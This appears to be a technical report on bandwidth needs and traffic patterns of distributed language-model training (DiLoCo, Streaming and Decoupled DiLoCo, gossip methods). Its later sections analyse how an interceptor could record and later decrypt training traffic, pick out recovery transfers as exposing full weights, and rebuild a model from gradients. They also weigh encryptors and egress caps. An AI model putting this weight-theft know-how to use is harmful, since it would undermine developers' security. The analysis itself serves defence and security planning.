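Google's researchers set the quorum to one, so training could continue with a single working site. On its own, this setting made the models worse. In a test with eight sites and two generations of chips, the syncer usually merged only one site's copy at a time. The average text score was 51.4, compared with 54.4 when the syncer waited for all eight sites, and the average image score was 25.7, compared with 37.6.

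They solved this with a grace window, a short extra wait that gives slower sites a chance to join. It uses time that is available anyway, because the sites do not need the result until the overlap ends:

slack = overlap × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

If two steps of 5 seconds each overlap with communication, the syncer has 10 seconds. Reaching the quorum takes 1 second and synchronizing takes 4, which leaves 5 seconds of slack. The syncer can use most of this slack as a grace window and keep the rest as a safety margin, without any site having to stop. In the test, the grace window brought the scores back to 55.3 for text and 37.0 for images.

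The syncer also gives more weight to sites that have done more work. A site's weight is the number of tokens it has processed since the last update, multiplied by its tokens per step. Counting tokens in millions, a site that has completed 24 steps of 1 million tokens each has a weight of 24 × 1 = 24, and a site that has completed only 12 such steps has a weight of 12 × 1 = 12. A site that has completed all 24 steps with half its chips lost, and so at half a million tokens per step, has processed 12 million tokens and has a weight of 12 × 0.5 = 6. The weighting doesn't affect the traffic, since every site in the merge sends the same fragment.

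### One fragment at every step

In Google's experiments, the model has 24 fragments, H is 24 and the overlap is two steps. Since there are as many fragments as steps in a round, one fragment leaves each site at every step and one merged fragment comes back. Once training is under way, the pattern looks like this:

| Step | Fragment that leaves | Merged fragment that arrives | Fragments still in transit |
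|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 23 | 24 and 1 |
| 26 | 2 | 24 | 1 and 2 |
| 27 | 3 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| 28 | 4 | 2 | 3 and 4 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 48 | 24 | 22 | 23 and 24 |
| 49 | 1 | 23 | 24 and 1 |

If all fragments were the same size, a site training the example model would transfer about 83 megabytes (2,000 / 24) per step in each direction. It would still send 2 gigabytes per round, as in plain DiLoCo with the same H, but without the long silence and the large burst. In practice, the embedding fragment interrupts this even flow once per round.

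The status messages are tiny by comparison. With 24 fragments, each message contains 49 counters, or about 400 bytes at 8 bytes per counter, plus a small record of how far the other parts of the system have progressed. A site sends one after every step, whether or not the syncer then fetches a fragment from that site.

The syncer's location determines which of these messages cross the wide-area link. Google divides the syncer into shards, one for each site. If each shard is next to its site, the site's fragments travel only a short distance, and the link mainly carries the averaging between shards. The bandwidth simulation in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* fits this arrangement, since it models the long-distance traffic as an exchange among the data centres. If the whole syncer is in one place, all the other sites send their fragments and status messages there over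 the link.

Streaming DiLoCo exchanges fragments on a timetable fixed before training begins. Decoupled DiLoCo keeps the order of the fragments, but the exact time of each exchange shifts with computing speed, network delays and failures. In a real run that trained a 12-billion-parameter model across eight sites in the United States, each exchange reliably fitted within one training step.

### The recovery transfer

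A site that pauses briefly can simply resume with slightly old parameters, because the normal cycle replaces every fragment within one round. After a long absence or a complete restart, it needs a recent copy of the parameters and of the optimizer state, which the syncer does not have. The site gets them through a recovery transfer:

1. The returning site connects to the syncer and waits for the next merged fragment, which carries a stamp showing how far training has progressed.
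2. It sends this stamp to a healthy site and asks for a copy of its state.
3. The healthy site continues training until it has received the same stamp from the syncer, and then sends its parameters and optimizer state.
4. During the transfer, the returning site stores all new fragments from the syncer. It applies them when the copy is complete and resumes training.

With AdamW, the copy is three times the size of the model, or 6 gigabytes for the example model at 16 bits per value. Google limits the transfer to one round, so the returning site receives at least 250 megabytes per step on top of the usual 83, or about four times the normal volume, for 24 steps. If the sites store these values at 32 bits, the transfer is twice as large.

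Unlike the rest of the traffic, this transfer flows mostly one way, from the healthy site to the returning one. It is also the only time two sites in Decoupled DiLoCo communicate directly instead of through the syncer.

Recovery transfers also happen without a failure, because a developer who adds spare chips to a run uses the same procedure to bring in the new sites. Google simulated a run that had four sites at all times and up to 16 when more chips were free, as they might be at night. Each expansion from four sites to 16 would cause 12 recovery transfers. In data-parallel training, the model and optimizer state also have to be copied to a new site, but all the other sites have to wait for the copy to finish.

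### Sites that send at different times

*Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling* (Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues, 2024) describes the earliest asynchronous version of DiLoCo, in which each site sends its whole update, rather than fragments, to a central server as soon as it finishes its inner steps. The server updates the shared model, and the site fetches the new version and continues. Each site's link still carries model-sized bursts separated by long silences, now with an upload followed by a download. Because bursts from different sites no longer coincide, the server's connection can have a lower peak.

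The first asynchronous attempts trained worse than DiLoCo even when all sites were equally fast, because outer momentum works poorly when the server applies updates one after another. Applying momentum less often helped, as did matching each site's number of inner steps to its speed. However, matching steps to speed also makes the rounds more equal in length, which could make the sites' traffic bursts coincide again. The server can also wait for a short grace period so that sites that finish at nearly the same time restart from the same model.

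In HALoS, Kim and colleagues added a second level of servers. Each region has a server that collects updates from nearby chips over fast local links. After a set number of updates, the regional server sends their sum to a global server and keeps working while it waits for the new global model. Only the messages between servers cross regions, so a region with many groups of chips sends no more data per exchange than a region with one. The timing of these bursts depends on how quickly local updates arrive. In the setup with four regions, HALoS reached the same loss up to 7.5 times faster than DiLoCo and up to 2.1 times faster than the asynchronous method with one server.

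### Sites that exchange with changing partners

Gossip methods replace the exchange among all sites with exchanges within smaller, changing groups. In Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues' *NoLoCo* (2025), random pairs of sites exchange data every 50 steps. Each site sends its outer gradient and its parameters from the start of the round, since the two partners may have started with different parameters. For the example model, each site would therefore send 4 gigabytes per exchange. The starting parameters are known in advance, so a site can send them during the round, and only the 2-gigabyte outer gradient has to wait until the end.

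With NoLoCo, each site has to wait for only one partner. On 32 chips with very slow links, NoLoCo's steps took a quarter as long as DiLoCo's. But with only two sites, the partners are always the same, so the method reduces to ordinary DiLoCo.

If a developer splits the model into stages on different machines, NoLoCo also sends intermediate results along a new random path at every inner step. If those paths ran between sites, the link would carry traffic at every step and would no longer have long idle periods.

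*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) splits the exchange into two parts. The first averages the sites' parameters from the end of the previous round and can take the whole current round. The second mixes the newest outer gradients between pairs of sites, which must wait for this exchange to finish. This produces a long, low flow of traffic followed by a burst. One version restricts the second part to the most sensitive parameters, 43% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and another drops it completely, leaving only the long flow. *SPICE* (2026) instead makes gossip exchanges sparse. Its training speed hardly changed when the researchers reduced the links from 10 gigabits per second to 1, so the sites can't have waited long for the exchanges at either speed.

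*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (Shah and Blier, 2026) proposes choosing the groups according to the network's layout, and illustrates the schedules on a network of nine cities. It also proposes that equipment inside the network copy outgoing updates and add up incoming ones, which would reduce the traffic at each site. To add up ordinary updates, the equipment has to read them, so the sites' encryption would have to end there and whoever runs the equipment could see the contents.

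### Exchanges that avoid busy periods

Exchanging data at fixed intervals is inconvenient for a company whose chips also handle users' requests. In *Not Every Sync Is Safe*, Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues (2026) built a scheduler that delays DiLoCo's exchanges until there are fewer requests to handle. Exchanges can therefore be anywhere from 128 to 512 steps apart.

In a test on a single machine with eight chips, each exchange took about 8 seconds. Most of the scheduling rules did no better than making the same number of exchanges at random times, but a version that forecast the number of incoming requests reduced the share of answers that came too late from 6.54% to 5.09%. If the same link also carried the users' requests, the training bursts would tend to occur when that traffic was lowest.

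### Burstier or steadier than data-parallel training

One way to compare the methods is to divide the traffic in the busiest step by the average per step. The following figures are calculations for the example model with H = 24 and 16 bits per value:

| Method | Steps with an exchange, out of 24 | Sent in the busiest step | Busiest step ÷ average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 24 | 2 GB | 1 |
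| Plain DiLoCo | 1 | 2 GB | 24 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 8 equal fragments | 8 | 0.25 GB | 3 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 24 equal fragments | 24 | 0.083 GB | 1 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, large embedding fragment | 24 | 0.4 GB | 4.8 |
| LACCO, exchange spread over the whole round | 24 | 0.083 GB | 1 |

By this measure, plain DiLoCo is far burstier than data-parallel training. Asynchronous local SGD and HALoS are too, on any one site's or region's link, and their bursts come less regularly. Streaming DiLoCo has much smaller bursts than data-parallel training, but its traffic is still less even from step to step. Decoupled DiLoCo would match data-parallel training if its fragments were equal, but they are not, mainly because of the embedding table.

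The comparison changes when an observer measures traffic over fractions of a second. On the 10-gigabit link from the first section, a 2-gigabyte data-parallel exchange takes 1.6 seconds, while an 83-megabyte fragment takes 0.07 seconds. If a step lasts 5 seconds, Decoupled DiLoCo sends a short spike and then leaves the link almost idle until the next step, so its traffic is burstier than that of data-parallel training at this timescale.

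The operator of Decoupled DiLoCo can remove these spikes by slowing each fragment's transfer until it takes about a full step, provided the syncer still has time to merge the fragment before the overlap ends. Traffic is then nearly constant, apart from the embedding fragment and any recovery transfers. LACCO and the version of Factored Gossip DiLoCo without a second exchange similarly allow transfers to be spread over a whole round. Slowing transfers this way in data-parallel training would delay every step.

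## How much bandwidth a multi-site run needs

The average traffic between two sites depends on the size of the model, the number of bits the sites send for each parameter, the length of a training step and the number of steps between exchanges.

### The rate formula

In every round, each site sends one value for each of the model's N parameters. At b bits per value, this makes N × b bits. The round contains H steps of t seconds each, so the average rate in each direction is

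R = N × b / (H × t)

Data-parallel training is the case H = 1. Doubling H, doubling the step time, or halving the bits per value halves the rate. Dividing the model into fragments does not change the rate. The formula omits packet headers and encryption, which add slightly to the traffic.

N counts all the parameters, including those that a mixture-of-experts model leaves idle for most pieces of text, because each site holds a full copy. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model of this kind that has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. If its developers split the run between sites, each exchange would be as large as for an ordinary model with 535 billion parameters. But the model needs only about a twenty-third of the computation, so with the same chips and batch size its steps would be much shorter and its average data rate much higher.

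Larger models do not necessarily need faster links. On the same chips, a model with ten times as many parameters takes roughly ten times as long per step, so N and t rise together. In the Streaming DiLoCo simulations, Douillard and colleagues found that training models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters required between 1 and 5 gigabits per second (Gbps) in each case to spend 95% of the time computing. Data-parallel training needed about 100, 200 and 300 Gbps for the same three models. Adding chips to shorten the steps raises the required bandwidth again.

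### More than two sites

Two sites can simply swap their updates. Larger groups often pass them around a ring, as Google's bandwidth simulation for Decoupled DiLoCo assumes. With M sites, each site divides its update into M pieces. The pieces travel around the ring, and each site adds its own values before passing a piece on. After M − 1 transfers all the sums are complete, and another M − 1 transfers bring them to every site. Each transfer carries 1/M of an update, so the average rate becomes

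R = N × b / (H × t) × 2(M − 1) / M

The extra factor is 1 for two sites, 1.5 for four and 1.75 for eight, and it never reaches 2. If M sites use a central server instead, each site's link carries one full update in each direction, and the server's link carries M times as much.

Adding sites can also shorten each step. If a developer goes from two sites to eight of the same size and keeps the total batch the same, each step takes about a quarter of the time. The data rate per site then rises about sevenfold, because each site transfers 1.75 times as much data per step and steps happen about four times as often.

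### The running example

From here on, the running example is a model with 500 billion parameters, trained at two sites with 10-second steps and 16 bits per value. A full exchange is then 8 terabits, or 1 terabyte, in each direction. With H = 100, a round contains 1,000 seconds of training. The link can carry 400 Gbps each way. All the figures in this table are calculations:

| Traffic | Volume each way | Average rate | On the 400 Gbps link |
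|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, 16 bits | 1 TB every 10 s | 800 Gbps | Too slow: each exchange takes 20 s |
| Plain DiLoCo, H = 100, 16 bits | 1 TB every 1,000 s | 8 Gbps | 20-second burst |
| Plain DiLoCo, H = 100, 4 bits | 250 GB every 1,000 s | 2 Gbps | 5-second burst |
| 100 equal fragments, H = 100, 16 bits | 10 GB every 10 s | 8 Gbps | Steady 8 Gbps if spread over each step |
| 100 equal fragments, H = 100, 4 bits | 2.5 GB every 10 s | 2 Gbps | Steady 2 Gbps if spread over each step |
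| Recovery transfer | 5 TB, once, one way | 40 Gbps over one round | 100 seconds at full speed |

In the example, the sites start an exchange every 1,000 seconds. If they stop training during the 20-second burst, each round lasts 1,020 seconds and the average falls to 7.8 Gbps, a negligible difference.

The size of the recovery transfer is based on 10 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter and 4 for each of AdamW's two running averages. This total depends on how the developer stores these numbers. Douillard and colleagues count 12 bytes, with all three numbers stored at 32 bits, which would make the transfer 6 terabytes.

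Recovery may determine how fast a link the developer has to buy. An 8 Gbps link could carry the ordinary 16-bit exchanges if they overlapped perfectly with training, but a recovery transfer would take 5,000 seconds, or five rounds, even if it used the whole link. Decoupled DiLoCo allows only one round. For the transfer to finish in that time without disturbing the normal traffic, the link needs 48 Gbps, six times the average rate of the exchanges. With 4-bit exchanges, it needs 42 Gbps, or 21 times their average rate.

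### Why the average rate may not be enough

A link that carries exactly the average rate is fast enough only if training continues during the whole exchange. If the sites stop to wait, they need more bandwidth. Suppose they want to spend a share U of their time computing. They compute for H × t seconds per round, and on a link with bandwidth B the exchange takes N × b / B seconds. Therefore

U = (H × t) / (H × t + N × b / B)

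which gives

B = R × U / (1 − U)

At U = 50%, the required bandwidth equals R, because the sites spend as long sending as computing. At 95%, it is 19 times R. In the running example, reaching 95% requires 15,200 Gbps for data-parallel training without overlap, 152 Gbps for plain DiLoCo at 16 bits, and 38 Gbps for plain DiLoCo at 4 bits. The 400 Gbps link exceeds both DiLoCo figures, and with it plain DiLoCo would spend 98% of its time computing at 16 bits and 99.5% at 4 bits.

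Data-parallel training can work with less bandwidth than this because the chips calculate the gradient layer by layer, from the last layer of the model back to the first. The sites can exchange the gradient for the later layers while the chips are still working on the earlier ones. With this overlap, the required bandwidth lies between the average rate and the 19-fold figure. The simulations by Douillard and colleagues account for this overlap.

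### Where the figures of 198 and 0.84 Gbps come from

The comparison from the first section, 198 Gbps for data-parallel training against 0.84 for Decoupled DiLoCo, depends on several assumptions. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates a model with 5 billion parameters and calculates the bandwidth at which the sites would spend a given share of their time computing. For a share of 95%, the results in Gbps are:

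| Method | 2 sites, 1 s steps | 8 sites, 1 s steps | 2 sites, 5 s steps | 8 sites, 5 s steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 113 | 198 | 23 | 40 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The two well-known figures therefore apply to eight sites, very short steps and 4-bit exchanges. With 5-second steps, both methods need about a fifth as much bandwidth. Going from two sites to eight raises the requirement by about 75%, consistent with the ring factor.

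The data-parallel figures also fit the rate formula. At 16 bits and 1-second steps, the model produces 80 gigabits per step. The exchange has 0.72 seconds if it can run during the two thirds of a step in which the chips calculate the gradient, plus the short wait that a 95% share allows. That requires 111 Gbps, close to the simulated 113.

The formula matches the Decoupled DiLoCo simulation poorly. With H = 24 and 16 bits, the formula gives an average of 3.3 Gbps for two sites and 5.8 Gbps for eight, but the simulation requires only 1.9 and 3.3 Gbps. The paper does not explain the gap, and a link with less capacity than the average traffic would fall behind. At 4 bits and eight sites, the formula gives about 1.5 Gbps instead of 0.84 Gbps, so the reduction compared with data-parallel training would be about 136-fold instead of 236-fold. That is still a large reduction, but a developer planning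 a link would be wise to use the higher bandwidth figure.

### Training over slow links

Google did the real 12-billion-parameter run from the previous section across three sites in the western United States, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. According to Douillard, the run used 2 to 5 Gbps of wide-area bandwidth, which existing connections between data centres can often provide. It was about as fast as the same training with all the chips in one data centre.

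Data-parallel training over the same distances was more than 10 to 20 times slower, which is consistent with the formula. With eight sites in a ring and 16-bit values, each site would send 336 gigabits at every step, which takes 67 seconds at 5 Gbps and 168 seconds at 2 Gbps. With Decoupled DiLoCo and 24 equal fragments, each site would send 14 gigabits per fragment, including the ring factor, which takes 3 to 7 seconds at the same speeds.

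The researchers call the comparison "somewhat contrived" because they made no effort to reserve more than the minimum bandwidth. A developer who planned a large data-parallel run would arrange faster links in advance. The slowdown therefore shows that data-parallel training works poorly on spare network capacity, but it doesn't show that such training is impractical over long distances.

Covenant-72B, the run over ordinary internet connections described earlier, needed even less bandwidth. At 100 megabits per second, a participant could upload its 2-gigabyte message in under three minutes. With the same compression, an exchange in the running example would shrink from 1 terabyte to about 14 gigabytes, and the average rate at H = 100 would be 0.11 Gbps.

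### Very fast fibre as an alternative

A developer can also build a link fast enough for the traffic instead of reducing it. WhiteFiber offers 136 terabits per second (Tbps), or 136,000 Gbps, between its two data centres, which are 83 kilometres apart. Lagonsin reports that an earlier test on the same route reached 111.2 Tbps. Internet2's *Building hyperscale infrastructure for AI research* describes another dedicated network, which connects two data centres 300 kilometres apart at 57.6 Tbps and has a planned total capacity of over 138 Tbps.

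The next table shows how the running example would do on these links. It assumes 16-bit values and no overlap, so training stops during every exchange, and it takes the advertised speeds as available in each direction. The last two columns give the share of time spent computing:

| Link | Time to send 1 TB | Data-parallel | Plain DiLoCo, H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Gbps, as in Google's 12-billion-parameter run | 1,600 s | 0.6% | 38% |
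| 400 Gbps, as in the running example | 20 s | 33% | 98% |
| 57.6 Tbps, Internet2 | 0.14 s | 98.6% | over 99.9% |
| 136 Tbps, WhiteFiber | 0.06 s | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

On either of the two fastest links, data-parallel training loses less than 2% of its time to communication. DiLoCo could save at most that much, and it might affect model quality. At 5 Gbps, even plain DiLoCo spends most of its time waiting. The running example would need 4-bit values, a larger H, or overlap, and probably more than one of these.

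Tests on real hardware also suggest that, with fast links, distance can have almost no effect on training speed. Haim says in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* that training across WhiteFiber's two sites ran at close to single-site speed, even with the methods that communicate most. Haim works for DriveNets, which supplied the network, so this is a vendor's account of its own product. NVIDIA reports that its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model trained at over 96% of single-site speed when split between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, with roughly 1,500 GPUs in each. At 16 bits per parameter, one data-parallel exchange of a model this size is 5.4 terabits, so one exchange per 10-second step would average 544 Gbps.

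Such links also have to cope with bursts of traffic. Juniper's *Training over 50km 800GE links with PTX routers* (2025) describes a test in which only four GPUs could send up to 800 Gbps between the sites in each direction. Training traffic usually consists of only a few flows, which are hard to distribute evenly over several lines, and long-distance bandwidth is too expensive for the operator to buy plenty of spare capacity.

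Distance makes congestion harder to control because feedback takes longer to reach the sender. On WhiteFiber's link, a round trip takes 0.9 milliseconds, long enough for a site to send another 15 gigabytes at 136 Tbps. Haim explains that the switches at the edge of each data centre have unusually large buffers, which hold the excess until the senders slow down. Without them, the network would lose packets, and even a small loss can leave the GPUs idle.

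Very large models could exceed the capacity of even very fast fibre. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run from the first section, with 5-second steps, would train a model with 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits, data-parallel training between two sites would need an average of 230 Tbps, well above WhiteFiber's capacity. With H = 100, the average would fall to 2.3 Tbps, and using 4-bit values as well would reduce it to 0.58 Tbps. If models become this large, developers may want both fast fibre and infrequent exchanges.

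### What frontier developers use

Google has said more than most about its methods, but it has not described Decoupled DiLoCo as its standard way to train leading models. In the April 2026 announcement, Douillard calls tightly synchronised training "highly effective for today's state-of-the-art models", and the company is exploring alternatives for future ones. Google also says there that the method is practical for production-level training, but it names no released Gemini model trained that way.

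The largest model the paper reports training has 12 billion parameters, and the experiments used thousands of chips. The failure tests with over a million chips were simulations. The paper also cites the Gemini team's 2025 description of a method that keeps all chips synchronised and continues training with fewer chips after a failure. This suggests that Google trained that generation of Gemini synchronously.

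The networks that companies build are weaker evidence of how much bandwidth a multi-site run needs. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and data-centre industry, describes three Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away. It reports that Google is upgrading sites in the area with high-bandwidth fibre. Shilov names Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies working on "scale-across" networks, which connect AI clusters in different regions.

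An outsider can infer more about the training method from a slow link between sites than from a fast one. If two sites had only 5 Gbps between them, the outsider could rule out data-parallel training of a 500-billion-parameter model at any reasonable speed. A 136 Tbps link would rule out neither data-parallel training nor DiLoCo. A developer would install fast fibre for data-parallel training, but DiLoCo traffic could also use a small part of its capacity, with datasets, backups and users' requests in the rest. To calculate the actual traffic, the outsider would also need the model's size, the step time, H and the bits per value, and developers of closed models rarely publish all of these.

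## What the link carries and how much an interceptor would have to store

Someone who taps the wide-area link can copy the encrypted traffic and keep it in the hope of decrypting it later. Whether the decrypted traffic would give them a working model depends on the training method, since some methods send the model's parameters and others send only changes to them.

### What each method sends

The table assumes that the interceptor has already broken the encryption. The last column lists what they would still need to obtain a trained model:

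| Traffic | Payload | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel training | Gradients | Starting parameters, AdamW's settings, every exchange |
| DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo | Outer gradients, whole or in fragments | Starting parameters, the outer optimizer's settings, every exchange |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, a syncer shard at each site | Outer gradients, in fragments | The same, plus the rule for merging |
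| Decoupled DiLoCo, whole syncer in one place | Parameters, in fragments | Nothing, after one full round |
| Asynchronous local SGD and HALoS | Updates to the server, parameters back | Nothing, after one download |
| NoLoCo | Outer gradients and parameters | Nothing, after one exchange |
| Recovery transfer | Parameters and optimizer state | Nothing |

In every case, the interceptor also has to work out how the numbers fit together into layers and how the model splits text into tokens.

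The two rows for Decoupled DiLoCo differ because the sites and the syncer exchange parameter fragments, while the syncer's shards average outer gradients among themselves. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* does not state where the shards were placed, but its bandwidth simulation is consistent with shards beside the sites and outer gradients on the wide-area link. The paper's 4-bit compression also suggests this placement, because it applies only to the shards' averaging and would not shrink parameter fragments sent to a distant syncer.

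Putting the whole syncer in one place would make theft much easier. In the running example, one round takes about 17 minutes and carries 1 terabyte, which would include every fragment of the model. The fragments would come from different training steps, but the sites train with such mixtures all the time.

Recovery transfers expose the parameters no matter where the shards are, because one site sends its copy directly to another. In the running example, 1 of the 5 terabytes is the model, and the rest is optimizer state that would help a thief continue the training.

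### Rebuilding a model from its updates

Gradients are enough to keep a copy of a model up to date, as the backup system in *Checkmate* (2025) demonstrates. A network switch copies a training run's gradients to separate machines, which apply the same optimizer to their own copy of the model. These machines skip the compute-intensive work of running text through the model and computing gradients, so ordinary processors can keep up. An interceptor with the decrypted gradients, a starting copy of the model and the optimizer's settings could do the same.

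For DiLoCo, the interceptor would use the outer optimizer to apply each outer gradient to the previous shared parameters, as the sites do. They would not need the training text or AdamW's settings. They could guess the outer learning rate and momentum, starting with the published values, and check which combination produces a model that predicts text well.

The starting parameters are harder to get because they are usually random numbers, which sites can generate from a shared seed without sending them over the link. An interceptor could instead use a stolen checkpoint or a recovery transfer from later in the run, although either might lack the outer momentum. In Decoupled DiLoCo, for instance, the momentum stays in the syncer. But with a momentum factor of 0.9, the last 44 rounds determine about 99% of it, so an interceptor who had recorded the previous 12 hours of traffic in the running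 example could largely reconstruct it.

The interceptor also has to record both directions. With two sites, each direction carries only half of what goes into the average, so a model rebuilt from one direction alone would go wrong in every round.

A short gap does less damage. With the original DiLoCo settings, each outer gradient eventually moves the parameters by seven times its own size. If the interceptor misses one round, the rebuilt parameters end up off by seven times that round's outer gradient, but the error then stops growing. The model might still work, though probably less well.

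### How much there is to record

The next table calculates the storage for a 90-day run of the running example. The last row assumes the SparseLoCo compression from Covenant-72B, with H = 100:

| Traffic | Average rate | Per day, one direction | 90 days, both directions | Storage cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, 16 bits | 800 Gbps | 8.64 PB | 1,555 PB | $18.9 million |
| DiLoCo, 16 bits | 8 Gbps | 86 TB | 15.6 PB | $189,000 |
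| DiLoCo, 4 bits | 2 Gbps | 22 TB | 3.9 PB | $47,000 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.11 Gbps | 1.2 TB | 0.2 PB | $2,600 |

A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes. The costs use $12.16 per terabyte per year, an upper estimate from *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues, 2026). The interceptor cannot compress the recording to save space, because well-encrypted data looks like random noise.

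The data-parallel row assumes a link of at least 800 Gbps. On the example's 400 Gbps link, the interceptor could record at most 4.32 petabytes per day in each direction. The run would take at least twice as long, so the total recorded would be the same.

A recording of the traffic is of little use for rebuilding a model from its updates unless it is complete, and less traffic makes a complete recording cheaper to store. A well-funded state could probably afford the storage in any row of the table. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states, assumes attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion. Low-communication training makes more difference to groups with less money, because more of them could afford the storage.

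It also makes the recording equipment simpler if the sites spread their traffic out. At a steady 8 Gbps, the equipment has to write 1 gigabyte per second in each direction, which a few ordinary drives can manage. Plain DiLoCo sends its terabyte in 20 seconds, so the equipment must briefly handle 50 gigabytes per second. The storage estimates leave out the tap itself, and Blanco-Romero and colleagues also exclude the cost of gaining access to the traffic, which they describe as significant and highly variable.

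Other traffic in the same tunnel and constant-rate padding both add to what an interceptor must store, since the interceptor cannot tell which packets belong to the training run. If the operator used padding to keep the 400 Gbps link full, the interceptor would have to store 4.32 petabytes per day in each direction, even if only 2 Gbps of the traffic were real.

### Decrypting the recording later

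A future quantum computer could break the key exchange, the procedure two devices use to agree on a secret key over an open line. The cipher that protects the data would remain secure with long enough keys. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite surveys in which experts give roughly even odds that a quantum computer will break RSA-2048, a widely used form of public-key encryption, within 15 years.

Operators can make an attacker repeat the quantum computation by changing keys often, but only if the devices exchange fresh random values each time. In TLS 1.3, the protocol behind most secure websites, the key update derives each new key from the old one, so an attacker who succeeds once can read the whole session. Blanco-Romero and colleagues tested web and remote-login protocols rather than IPsec or MACsec, but the principle applies to any link whose devices agree on keys this way.

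Frequent key changes protect outer gradients much better than they protect parameters. If the link in the running example exchanges new keys every hour, a 90-day run uses 2,160 keys. Someone rebuilding the model from outer gradients, beginning at the start of training, needs nearly all of them. A recovery transfer, which carries the full parameters, takes 100 seconds at full speed, so one key, or at most two, would expose the entire model.

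The operator can also remove the weakness by using a post-quantum key exchange, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Some encryptors accept keys that staff install in advance, in which case there may be no key exchange to record.

A model that an interceptor can read only after 15 years may be worth little by then, although the recording could still reveal private training data that the model memorised. If someone steals the keys or finds a flaw in the encryptor, a recording could become useful within months.

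### Encryptors that can handle the traffic

Lower traffic also makes strong encryption easier to buy. The US National Security Agency (NSA) certifies special encryptors for classified networks, and General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE-ES10 (KG-185A) Encryptor* describes one that handles 10 Gbps in each direction. That is enough for the running example's 8 Gbps if the sites send fragments at a steady rate. It would also have handled the 2 to 5 Gbps that Douillard reports for Google's 12-billion-parameter run.

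Plain DiLoCo fits less well because its 1-terabyte burst takes 800 seconds at 10 Gbps. Sites that stopped training to wait would spend only 56% of their time computing. Even with fragments, recovery would take too long. Normal 16-bit traffic leaves 2 Gbps free, so a recovery transfer would take 5.6 hours, or 20 rounds, while Decoupled DiLoCo allows only one round. A faster device would solve this. NATO's catalogue entry *KG-142* lists an NSA-certified encryptor from Viasat at 100 Gbps, about twice the 48 Gbps that exchanges and recovery need together.

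Data-parallel training is at the limit of this equipment. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions* advertises up to 800 Gbps in each direction from a single unit. That equals the average rate of the running example, so it leaves no capacity for packet headers or other traffic. Ordinary MACsec, which Microsoft already uses throughout Azure, is less of an obstacle.

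The draft by Thiergart and colleagues has stricter requirements. It calls for two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. The link can then run only as fast as the slower device. General Dynamics claims that its fastest unit is eight times as fast as any other Ethernet encryptor. If so, a developer would need about eight of a competitor's units in parallel to match it, whereas a 10 or 100 Gbps link would need only one device from each supplier.

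According to Thiergart and colleagues, NSA-certified encryptors are available only to the government and its contractors. The draft requires other companies to use devices that meet Level 3 of the US government's FIPS 140-3 standard, but it leaves open whether that level is enough to protect against a state.

### Caps on outgoing data

Some developers limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold their models. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which rely on the large size of a model's weights. Copying the weights out quickly causes unusual traffic, which the company can detect and block. Anthropic expects to lower the limits until it becomes very difficult to steal a model before someone notices.

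The method works best when the system's normal output is small compared with the model. Greenblatt's 2024 proposal, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, estimates that over a model's lifetime, the servers answering users' requests probably send out no more than a few orders of magnitude more data than the model's size. If "a few" means three, the limit is 1,000 times the model's size. In 90 days, each site in the running example would send about 7,800 times the model's size at 16 bits, 1,900 times at 4 bits, and 110 times with SparseLoCo.

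A cap on the wide-area link has to let one exchange through per round. An uncompressed exchange is as large as the model, so a thief who used the whole cap could copy the model in the time of one round, whatever its size. Compressing the exchanges allows a lower cap, but the thief can compress the stolen model too. These are calculations for caps that just fit the average training traffic:

| Cap set for | Rate | Time to copy the model at 16 bits | Time to copy it at 4 bits |
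|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 16 bits | 8 Gbps | 17 minutes | 4 minutes |
| DiLoCo, 4 bits | 2 Gbps | 67 minutes | 17 minutes |
| SparseLoCo | 0.11 Gbps | 20 hours | 5 hours |

A thief could not use the whole cap without interrupting the training. With 1% of an 8 Gbps cap, copying the model at 16-bit precision would take 28 hours and add 10 gigabytes to each round. An operator who knows how large each exchange should be could notice the excess, so counting the data sent over this link may protect the model better than the cap does. The thief would also have to divert the data or control a machine at the other site, and anyone with enough access to that site could copy its model directly.

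A cap that offered real protection would make ordinary DiLoCo impractical. Stealing a 16-bit copy would take 30 days under a cap of about 3 megabits per second. Each 4-bit exchange would then take a week, so H would have to be about 65,000. With SparseLoCo's compression, H could be about 3,600, which is closer to the values researchers have tested but still far above the 30 in Covenant-72B.

Thiergart and colleagues recognise this conflict. Their cap assumes that models are much larger than the data that has to leave, and they call for other controls where this is not true. Their draft requires each "weight enclave", the isolated network that holds a model, to stay within one facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Anything too large for the cap has to be moved on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under these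 rules, and they have not yet set the cap or decided whether long-distance links can be secured against states.

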